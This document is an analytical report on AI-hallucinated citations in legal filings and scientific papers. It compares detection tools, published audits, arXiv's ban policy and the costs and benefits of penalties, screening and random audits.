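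The agents also wasted steps. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps on passages that typically contained two citations, and it ran out of steps on 29.5% of the passages. When a search found nothing, it often repeated the same search instead of concluding that the case was missing. The longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000 citations, so a full check could take thousands of steps.

Software misses wrong page numbers for two reasons. The first is that free copies of opinions often lack the page numbers of the printed reporters. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents opened had no page numbers or no usable text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) removed that obstacle by giving the models the text of the cited page. Across fourteen model configurations, they caught at least 93% of citations to an unrelated case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong page, they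 caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The second reason is that they tended to accept a page that discussed the right subject even when it did not support the specific point.

Stricter checking also produced more false alarms. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of citations to the wrong page but wrongly flagged 35% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong-page citations and flagged only 4% of valid ones. Telling models to verify support on the exact page raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Some of the wrong-page citations may have been harmless, since a nearby page can support the same point. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the intended answers 84% to 88% of the time.

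Models did much better in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026). Seven models received the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 one-line claims about them. Some claims were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and others added something the decision never mentioned. The best models classified up to 97% of the claims correctly. Additions were harder to catch than contradictions, and invented but plausible precedents caused the largest drop in accuracy.

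These results are compatible because a model with the whole opinion in front of it can usually tell when a lawyer has reversed the outcome, but has more trouble noticing that support is missing, especially when the language and subject look right. A lawyer who pads a brief with real but irrelevant cases produces this second kind of error. *Singh v. Gonzales*, another of Sethi's citations, was about reopening a case after the deadline, but he cited it on whether an asylum seeker was believable. Software would have a fair chance of catching that error, because *Singh* barely mentions credibility. A case that discusses credibility at length but reaches a different rule would be much harder to catch.

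### When two models have to agree

Demir's October 2026 test measures what models do when no authority fits. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must choose which of five short statements describes what that case decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case. Every passage also had a sixth option, "none of these".

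When no statement was right, the models still chose one 30% to 86% of the time. The lowest figure came from Jev, a "decision model", which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. But Jev also wrongly answered "none" in 26% of the passages where a correct statement was available, compared with less than 8% for every ordinary language model in the test.

Demir then tried accepting an answer only when two models agreed, and sending the rest to a person. These are the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary language models, alone and paired with a cheap decision model called pplx-decider.

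| Share of all passages | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review by a person | 3.0% | 12.7% |

Requiring agreement halves the wrong citations and adds only about 1% to the computing cost, but it quadruples the unnecessary reviews. If a wrong citation is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary review, the two methods are equally good when 18.4*k* + 3.0 = 9.4*k* + 12.7, which gives a *k* of about 1.1. Requiring agreement is better when *k* is higher. In court, a wrong citation can lead to a hearing and a fine, while a review may take a few minutes, so *k* is probably far higher.

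The second model helps much less than an independent checker would, because the two models tend to miss the same things, as the lawyers in *Lacey* did. In about half of the cases where Gemini was wrong, pplx-decider chose the same wrong statement.

The test also differs from a support check because the models saw the passage that cited the case but not the cited opinion, so they had to infer what the case decided from context or memory. A checker that opens the opinion should do better. Demir's results are more relevant to situations where a lawyer asks a chatbot for a case and no suitable one exists, which is how *Mata* began.

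### Who should run the check

A checker is most useful before filing, and ABA Journal reports that companies have released a growing number of products for filers over the past year. In the earlier example where judges look up the citations in 15% of filings, skipping the lookup cost a filer $75 on average, and doing it by hand cost $110. If software reduces the lookup to five minutes, it costs $25, which makes checking cheaper than skipping.

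Separate citation-checking software doesn't help lawyers who think they have nothing to check, because they won't run it, however easy it is to use. The lookup should therefore be part of the tool that writes the draft. Hicks describes a connector that lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener while they work, though somebody still has to switch it on.

Buyers have little evidence for choosing between products. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* reports a test on lawyers' filings from 68 federal matters in which a judge had identified possible AI errors. The company's software raised at least one issue in every document, but a program that flagged everything would have achieved the same result, because the sample contained no clean briefs. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a free, open-source tool that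 takes about eight minutes per document to check whether cited cases exist and support the claims they are cited for. Its developers likewise tested it on 26 filings known to contain false citations. A useful test would include ordinary briefs and report false positives.

An opponent has a stronger motive than the filer to find an error, and cheaper searches should strongly affect how often opponents look. In the inspection game, a search cost $110, and 22 of every 1,000 filings contained a fabrication. If software cut the cost of a search to $10, the predicted number would fall to two per 1,000, because filers would know that somebody was likely to check. That prediction is optimistic because it assumes that opponents respond to small savings. In *LNU*, a free lookup would have exposed both fake cases, but the government's lawyers either did not run one or did not report the result. In *Withers*,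 the opponents were filing invented cases themselves. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that the judge barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her district for two years.

A citation check by the court at filing would cover everyone, including people without lawyers, before an opponent spends anything. The National Law Review article proposes building one into CM/ECF, the federal courts' electronic filing system. Courts already automate simpler checks. *Improving document processing with automation*, from the National Center for State Courts, describes software in Texas that checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. Nobody seems to have published results from a court that looks up every citation at filing, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on tests outside court.

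A court system could easily look up every citation it receives. Free Law Project's service normally allows 60 citations a minute, so checking 100,000 filings a year with eleven citations each would take about 13 days. But with a false-flag rate of 5%, around 43,000 of those filings would have at least one false flag, more than court staff could investigate.

The court could instead send the filer a list of the citations that the filing system could not match, and ask for a link, a copy or a correction within a few days. A lawyer could answer for a genuine Westlaw citation in a minute, and would discover that a case was invented when trying to find a copy. Court staff would need to look only at the filings that got no satisfactory answer. The request would also remind lawyers to check their citations, and unlike a standard certificate, it would name the specific ones in doubt.

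eCourtDate's *AI Detection*, a commercial product, already follows part of this approach. It screens filings for courts and sends every flag to a person, without rejecting anything itself. The company defends this policy on the reasonable ground that AI-text detectors can be wrong, especially about the work of non-native English speakers. A citation lookup is fairer in this respect because its result doesn't depend on how the prose sounds.

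Courts could also run the software on their own draft orders. A lookup would probably have caught the two invented cases in the Georgia divorce order before the judge signed it. False alarms matter less there, because a judge's staff have access to the paid databases and need to read the cases anyway.

If screening at filing only checks that the cited cases exist, opponents and judges may assume that somebody has also read them. The notice should therefore list the citations that matched a case in the database, and should not call the brief "verified".

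### What free databases leave out

Filers, opponents and courts need access to court decisions to check citations. Court opinions in the United States are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. According to Liu and colleagues, PACER charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single search. CourtListener is free, but Hicks notes that its filings come mostly from federal courts. Free Law Project plans to add dockets and filings from five states.

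The gaps affect each kind of check differently. The main problem for an existence check is the Westlaw or Lexis number. Lawyers usually also give the court's docket number, which offers another way to find the case. Avianca's lawyers used PACER in this way. A support check requires the full text, and the page numbers if the opinion is long.

Checking whether a decision is still good law is the hardest part to do for free. *Casey*, the overruled abortion decision, would pass checks of whether it exists and what it says. The established citators, Shepard's from LexisNexis and KeyCite from Westlaw's owner, come with paid subscriptions. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Filevine launched a commercial AI competitor in September, which its chief executive says performs at least as well. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that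 more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label.

These limits affect self-represented litigants most. They can use CourtListener's public lookup page, but it handles one citation at a time, and the version that checks a whole brief is for software developers. If the page finds nothing, a lawyer can check Westlaw, but someone without a subscription may have no way to tell whether the citation is fabricated or the case is just missing from CourtListener's database. A public terminal in the courthouse with access to a paid database would help.

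Access to court decisions is better in Canada. CanLII, a nonprofit run by the country's law societies, provides free decisions from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for those made after 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that said checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a reasonable claim there but not one American judges can make. Free access doesn't ensure that lawyers run the search, though. The lawyer in *Ko v. Li* filed her fake citations in Ontario, where she could have checked them for free.

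## Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers are easier to study in bulk than court filings. Millions are free to download, each lists its references in a fairly standard form, and large free indexes cover most of the works they cite. Researchers can check every reference in a collection, including those in papers nobody has complained about, and calculate what share are invented. Court records don't include the total needed to do this. The researchers have found that invented references are still rare but increasing quickly, and that most of them remain after expert review.

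### Two studies with very different rates

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with an identifier, such as a PubMed number, the team retrieved the matching record and compared it with the reference as printed. They used filters to remove harmless discrepancies, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining cited titles. They classed a reference as an error if they found the work under another identifier, and as fabricated if they couldn't find it in any of the four.

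Investigators checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in early 2026, based on data through mid-February. The method's precision was 91%, so around 360 of the references classed as fabricated probably refer to real works. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the team did not estimate recall, so nobody knows how many fabrications the method missed.

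In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in another 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, which hosts preprints (papers posted before peer review) in physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints; SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law; and a sample of PubMed Central. The researchers ignored identifiers, searched for each reference's title in two large indexes, and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to help remove websites and other non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles. That cut the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further.

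Some real works still had no match, just as CourtListener had no match for 10% of the citations in old appeal briefs. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this by using the years before chatbots as a baseline. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to AI, without deciding which references were invented. The excess they found in August 2025 was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend held until December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

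Both studies cover PubMed Central, but their figures for it differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found there in more than three years.

| | Lancet audit | Study of four collections |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | Only those with an identifier | Academic references with or without one |
| What counts as invented | A particular reference whose title is in no database | The rise in the unmatched share since before chatbots |
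| Invented references per 10,000 in PubMed Central | About 1.3 (late 2025) | 27 (August 2025) |

The audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so about 1.3 of every 10,000 references it checked were fabricated.

Most of the gap probably comes from the 28.5 million references that the audit skipped because they had no identifier. An invented work has no identifier, so the audit could catch it only if it carried a real paper's identifier. A reader's comment on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' matching software often attaches one by mistake. For the audit's overall rate to reach 0.27%, about 1.1% of the skipped references would have to be invented, which seems possible.

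The higher estimate would be inflated if anything else, such as slower indexing of new work, made titles harder to find after 2022. It also misses some invented references, because the method accepts a title if several papers on Google Scholar cite it. An invented reference that spreads from paper to paper eventually counts as real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that exist on Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. The Lancet figure is therefore better read as a minimum, and the higher estimate as a rough estimate of the total.

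In both studies, the steepest increase began in mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes part of the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints skip this wait and their rates rose sharply at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the change came when AI tools began searching the web and compiling citations themselves. Neither study can show that a chatbot invented a particular reference, and Topaz's team also suspects paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. But the arXiv fields with more signs of AI writing also had more invented references.

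### What expert reviewers miss

Invented references can get through peer review even when the reviewers are specialists in the field. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff had checked each reference by hand. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, so the references got through at least 159 reviews in total.

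Some of the invented references were easy to spot without expertise. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another began "Firstname Lastname". Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as complete inventions. Another 27 mixed real and false details, for instance by crediting a group of real co-authors with a paper they never wrote. Four gave a working link to a different paper, which would reassure a reviewer who clicked the link without reading the paper's title.

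The NeurIPS papers can't show what share of invented references reviewers catch, because any that a reviewer caught would probably not be in the accepted version. Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring this by comparing 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since some unmatched references are real works that should have stayed in. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact had lower rates and the bottom tenth had higher ones, but there was no clear trend in between.

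In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language technology. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers focused on references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

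Reviewers miss many invented references because each paper usually contains so few. About two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspect references, in lists that typically contain about 40. Only a reviewer who knew that specific literature would notice them without looking them up. Conferences now ask reviewers to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics, and some threaten to reject reviewers' own submissions if their reviews are late. At two minutes each, looking up 40 references takes 80 minutes. A reviewer has little reason to spend that time when several others are reading the same paper and nobody has the job of checking the list. In *Lacey*, too, several people shared the work and nobody had the job of checking the citations.

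Extra authors seem to help, in contrast to the earlier example of three checkers who count on each other. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references fell sharply as the number of authors rose. However, the difference might come from experience rather than from more people checking. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

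### Screening by conferences

Some conferences have begun checking references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers and found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them. The organisers issued a statement on desk-rejecting such papers, which means rejecting them without further review.

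A conference that rejects papers for invented references needs to be sure that the references are false. Sakai and colleagues used software to flag every reference whose title did not closely match anything in their databases, then checked the flagged papers by hand.

| Suspect references in the paper | Papers flagged | Share with a confirmed invention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
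| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

Only 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers contained an invented reference, which is another example of the base-rate problem. If the researchers had checked only papers with four or more suspect references, they would have had just 77 to check, but they would have found only 59 of the 295.

A person still needs to check the results of ready-made software. Badalova and Mayr tried five free checkers on 104 references from three documents, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker, which Sakai's team built, flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. The test was small, but a tool that flags roughly a quarter to half of sound references can't be used on its own to decide whether to reject a paper.

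The databases can also be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers where the listed authors seemed not to match those of the cited work. In 229 cases, the reference was correct and the publisher's database was wrong. After repeated searches by hand, the researchers confirmed 3 invented references in papers from the field's largest symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained at least one.

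Even when a reference is confirmed to be invented, the author who cited it may not have invented it. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties because authors can copy false entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Ansari found one of the invented NeurIPS references in an early version of another paper, and suspects that a language model had learned it there. This is a good reason not to accuse anyone of fraud over a single reference, but a weaker excuse for carelessness, because an author who tried to open the source would have found that it didn't exist. Conferences could reasonably ask for a correction when one reference is false and reject a paper when several are.

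Authors can also use safer tools. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from AI tools built for academic search, such as Consensus and Elicit. These tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They still sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

Conference screening would be fairly easy to evaluate by repeating the method of Sakai and colleagues on the ACL 2026 proceedings. If the final check worked, the share of affected papers should fall from 1.91% at ACL 2025 to almost nothing. That would show that the organisers had removed the invented references, but not that authors had become more careful. To find that out, the organisers would have to check submissions as they arrive in 2026 and 2027 and compare the two years. They should also read a sample of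 the corrected references, because an author who learns that a cited work doesn't exist can replace it with a real but irrelevant one, as Sethi did in *LNU*.

### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors would face a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples included hallucinated references and remarks left by the chatbot. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv regards the ban as enforcement of its existing policies, and that it finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints.

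The high threshold protects authors who use AI carefully, since fluent chatbot prose alone is not enough for a ban. An invented reference is weaker evidence than a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment, which can hardly have an innocent explanation. The reference might come from a bad database entry, so a moderator should at least ask the author where it came from before imposing a ban.

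The blog Economist Writing Every Day notes that all listed authors face the penalty. This seems harsh on, say, a statistician who ran one analysis and never saw the reference list, but arXiv's reasoning is that every author takes responsibility for the whole paper. arXiv makes exceptions for people who were listed without their consent. It also makes exceptions for collaborations of thousands, though not for a team of five, because it trusts the large collaborations to identify and discipline the member responsible. Joint responsibility gives each author a reason to ask who checked the references, but it would be more useful if arXiv also required the team to name that person.

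Dietterich also said that after the one-year ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference would have to accept each new paper before arXiv did. That requirement largely defeats the purpose of a preprint server. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later told CERN Courier that it applies only in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three reviewed papers.

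The most serious doubt is whether arXiv can enforce the rule. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. He argues that authors will have little incentive to change if staff punish only a few offenders.

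A rough calculation supports him. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv gained 3,353 invented references in August 2025. If affected papers contained two each on average, that is about 1,700 papers a month. At one hour per case, including appeals, judging them all would take about ten full-time staff. If arXiv instead issued 50 bans a month, an affected paper would have about a 3% chance of leading to one. A year's exclusion is a heavy penalty for a researcher who posts often, so some people might check their references even at that risk. But research on deterrence suggests that many would ignore a risk that low.

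Before the ban, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high as in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these papers for other faults.

Nobody seems to have published the number of bans or the rate of invented references since May. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet summarising a report in *Nature*, says only that arXiv banned a group of authors that month over hallucinated references. It also says that nearly 300 volunteer moderators now handle about 1,000 papers a day, and that arXiv is testing language models for moderation but is far from deploying them.

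Submissions have kept growing, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, almost twice the figure for September 2024 (Gault, 2026). In October, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). These totals don't show that the ban has failed, because the share of references that are invented could fall even as the number of papers rises.

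Researchers could get better evidence by extending the monthly rates of Zhao and colleagues past May 2026 and comparing arXiv with repositories that did not introduce a ban. If arXiv's rate rose by a tenth while the rates elsewhere doubled, the ban would probably have helped a good deal, even though a before-and-after comparison of arXiv alone would suggest it had failed. Including rejected manuscripts, as Zhao and colleagues did, would also help show how the ban worked.

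| Main effect of the ban | Rate in papers submitted to arXiv | Rate in papers arXiv posts | Rate in other repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check more | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Moderators catch more | Little change | Falls | May rise as authors resubmit |
| Careless authors go elsewhere | Falls | Falls | Rises |

The third outcome is a real possibility. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, warns in the *Nature* report that papers rejected by arXiv will become a problem for another platform.

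The best period to study is mid-May to the end of September 2026. After that, the limit on submissions probably changed who was submitting, since arXiv aimed it at the few authors who submit many poor papers. Two earlier rules also complicate the comparison. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review articles in computer science, and from January it required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

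arXiv's rule on review articles shows why such tests matter. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, reports that arXiv gave no quantitative evidence for the rule. AI-generated text was indeed more common in reviews than in other papers. But arXiv receives far more papers of other kinds, so the estimated number of AI-generated non-review papers, which the rule did not cover, was almost six times the number of AI-generated reviews.

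### Corrections and disclosure in journals

Journals have rarely corrected or retracted papers over invented references. Retraction Watch reports that publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers when the Lancet audit ended in February 2026. Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with an invented reference, partly because this might make authors check more closely. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the false references, as they might in a paper where 18 of the 30 references appear to be fabricated. He thinks a correction is more proportionate for papers with one or two incidental fakes.

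Topaz's approach seems better for readers, because 91% of the affected papers have only one or two invented references, and retracting all of them could discard sound results. It would probably deter less than automatic retraction, but fewer than 2% of these papers lead to any action, so acting more often should matter more than acting more severely. Journals could also check references before review, as the audit recommends. Taylor & Francis already returns papers to their authors when references look suspect, and usually rejects papers in which more than a small proportion are suspect. Publishers will adopt software checks at different times, so researchers could test the checks by comparing the change in a journal's rate of invented references after it adopts them with the change over the same period at journals that have not.

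The most common journal rule on AI requires authors to disclose using it. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu tested such rules in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, published in *PNAS* in March 2026. About 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had a policy on AI, but AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in those journals as in the others. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI.

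The evidence that disclosure rules have failed is the missing disclosures, not the growth in AI-assisted writing, which most of these rules allow. If a tenth of the 75,000 papers needed a disclosure, only about 1% of those included it, similar to the rough estimate for Canada's Federal Court. Authors have much the same reasons as the lawyers there not to disclose their use of AI.

He and Bu did not measure whether disclosure rules reduce invented references, but most of the data needed to do so exist. A researcher could combine the dates on which journals adopted their policies with the reference checks that Zhao and colleagues ran on PubMed Central. If the rate of invented references rose just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, disclosure would be a poor safeguard against them. The same comparison would work for journals that require a link to every cited source.

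## The remedies compared on one example

Nobody seems to have tested penalties, disclosure rules, software and audits against one another, but we can calculate how much each would have to achieve. In the earlier example, the full two-hour check costs a lawyer $600. Skipping it costs $150 on average, given a 5% chance of a fabrication, a 30% chance of detection and a $10,000 loss if the lawyer is caught.

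The table changes one quantity at a time and treats the check as all or nothing. Its figures are all invented or calculated from invented ones, so it shows how the remedies work but not how well they would work in a real court.

| Change | Cost of the check | Expected loss from skipping | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $150 | No |
| Getting caught costs $20,000 | $600 | $300 | No |
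| Getting caught costs $40,000 | $600 | $600 | Break-even |
| Software cuts the check to 28 minutes | $140 | $150 | Yes |
| Filers must disclose AI use, and nothing else changes | $600 | $150 | No |
| The court audits a random tenth of filings | $600 | $185 | No |
| The court screens every filing and finds every fabrication | $600 | $500 | No |

### One remedy at a time

A penalty works on its own only if it raises the filer's loss above $40,000. Some courts have ordered payments near or above that amount. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. UIC Law Library reports that a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

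Most filers who get caught pay far less. American courts imposed at least $145,000 in sanctions for fabricated citations in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. UIC Law Library counted more than 220 federal cases in the same quarter, which would make the average about $660. This average is rough because the $145,000 is a minimum and may include sanctions from state courts. Filers also lose work and reputation, but probably not enough to bring the total loss in a typical case near $40,000.

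Penalties that high would also do harm. Liu and colleagues warn that self-represented litigants who face heavy sanctions and cannot reliably check citations may give up AI, while professionals keep using it.

Software has to bring the cost of the check below $150, or half an hour of the lawyer's time. It can look up eleven cases in less than a minute, which leaves under three minutes to read each one. That is enough to find a quotation, but often not enough to follow a long opinion. A court may also refuse to accept a check done by software. In *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient*, Berman (2026) reports that a federal court in North Carolina had ordered lawyers to have an attorney or a supervised paralegal verify citations, and held that running checking software did not satisfy the order.

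A disclosure rule changes none of the four quantities directly. It helps only if it raises detection or the penalty, and the few declarations in Canada's Federal Court could have little effect on either. Readers also learn less from a declaration as AI use spreads. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit chose a different rule in November 2026, requiring a human to review every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). A reader can't see whether that review took place, but if a fabricated citation gets through, the rule makes it harder for the filer to argue that nobody needed to check it.

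Screening every filing has the largest effect on detection, but it still leaves the expected loss $100 short. The loss would be far smaller if the court let filers correct unmatched citations without a penalty. If a correction took an hour, skipping the check would cost only $15 on average (0.05 × $300), so filers could sensibly leave the lookup to the court. That may be acceptable, because the fabrications would still be corrected before an opponent or judge spent time on them. However, the court would be doing the filers' checking, and honest filers would spend some time answering false flags.

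Liu and colleagues suggest screening at or before filing and note that Stanford and Los Angeles County have already worked together on AI tools that screen default judgments for defects.

### Combinations that work

Smaller changes can be enough when combined. Suppose the court's screening raises detection to 90% and getting caught costs $15,000. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 0.90 × $15,000 = $675, more than the $600 cost of checking.

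A second combination needs no screening by the court. Software halves the cost of the check to $300, and judges regularly award fees to opponents who find fabrications. Those awards raise the filer's loss to $15,000 and give opponents a reason to look, which raises detection to 45%. The expected loss from not checking is about $338, so the filer again saves money on average by checking.

*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a ruling of this kind in *Support Community v. MPH International* from October 2025. The plaintiff's lawyer had told the defense about defective citations, and a federal court in California awarded fees for the work of dealing with them. The defendant could refile its motion without the invented cases but could not replace them with new authority or argument. A court can impose this restriction at no expense, and losing part of an argument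 may worry a lawyer more than a fine.

Both calculations assume that the filer either makes the full check or makes none. But a filer can spend $110 looking up the cases and skip reading them. This is already worth the money in the base example, and screening for invented cases strengthens only the incentive to look cases up, not the incentive to read them.

Suppose that after the lookup a draft still has a 5% chance of misrepresenting a real case, that somebody would notice 10% of the time, and that getting caught costs $10,000, as before. Reading the cases costs the remaining $490 and avoids an expected loss of $50. Even if software cut the reading to 15 minutes, or $75, it would cost more than it saved. If the court also read the cited cases in a random tenth of filings, detection would rise to 19% and the expected loss to $95, so the 15-minute reading would save more than it cost.

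### The filer no penalty moves

No penalty will persuade a lawyer to check the citations if the lawyer believes the research tool never invents cases, because *q* is then zero. A lawyer who puts the chance at 0.5% instead of 5% would need to face a loss of $400,000 to be persuaded.

Such a filer needs information, or a tool that looks up cases automatically. Courts could easily provide the information, but often don't. Liu and colleagues found that courts' instructions for self-represented litigants did not mention AI or invented citations, and give New Jersey's December 2024 guide as an example. An audit that finds a fabrication in the filer's own brief would be more convincing than a general warning.

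### How random audits would work

A random audit is a full check of a randomly chosen share of documents. No court seems to check citations at random, but judges sometimes order audits after finding a violation. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case from December 2025, the sanctions for unverified AI research included an internal audit of all the substantive filings.

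Some American courts and bar authorities use random checks to protect clients' money. New Jersey's courts have audited lawyers' trust accounts since 1981, mainly to teach lawyers the rules and secondarily to deter misuse. A computer selects firms at random, each with the same chance whatever its size. In 2024 the programme conducted 744 audits, and violations it had detected led to discipline for 16 lawyers, including three disbarments. In New York, by contrast, two of the state's judicial departments have rules that authorise such audits but have never set up a programme, according to LawLedgers' *Random Audits*.

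California began mandatory reviews with 100 randomly chosen firms in late 2025. Times of San Diego (2026) reports that lawyers at firms of every size were breaking important record-keeping rules. The State Bar of California reports that bank-reportable actions over insufficient funds in trust accounts fell from 1,402 in the 2023 fiscal year to 738 in 2025. That fall began well before the reviews, so it can't show that they work.

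For citations, the court should select filings at random for audit, rather than firms, because otherwise a firm that files 1,000 briefs a year would face no more audits than one that files a single brief. A well-known name on a brief wouldn't change its chance of selection. A fixed audit rate also wouldn't fall when penalties rise, whereas opponents in the inspection game search less.

Auditing a tenth of filings would raise detection from 30% to 37% if the audits found every fabrication in those filings, since 70% × 90% = 63% of fabrications would still escape. A full check costs $600 at the lawyer's rate, or an average of $60 for each filing the court receives. This is a small gain for the money. A court system with 100,000 filings a year would need 20,000 hours of checking, about eleven full-time staff.

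If audits were the only way to get caught, the penalties would have to be much larger. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that a deliberate cheat must stand to lose 9 times the gain when the chance of detection is 10%, and 19 times when it is 5%. A careless filer is harder to deter, because only one draft in twenty contains anything for an audit to catch. With a 10% chance of detection, our lawyer would have to risk losing $120,000, or 200 times the $600 saved.

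A smaller audit would deter few people but would measure how common fabrications are. Auditing 1% of the 100,000 filings would take about 2,000 hours. If 20 of the 1,000 audited briefs contained a fabrication, the court could estimate the true rate at 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

### What tax audits have taught

Tax authorities have tested random audits on a large scale. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* summarises the result as a modest rise in reported net income, all of it from self-reported income. It also cites American data in which reported wages rose by 0.4% after an audit and reported self-employment income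 rose by 7.5%.

Employers and banks report most other income to the tax authority, so audits have less to correct. Similarly, a working link to a cited case helps a court confirm that the case exists. If courts required links, auditors could spend their time checking whether the cases support the argument.

In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Advani, Elming and Shaw studied random audits of more than 53,000 British tax returns. People whose returns contained errors reported more tax for five years after the audit, but the others didn't change their behaviour. If 2% of briefs contain a fabrication, 10,000 random audits would catch about 200 such briefs, and the other 9,800 filers might learn only that they had passed.

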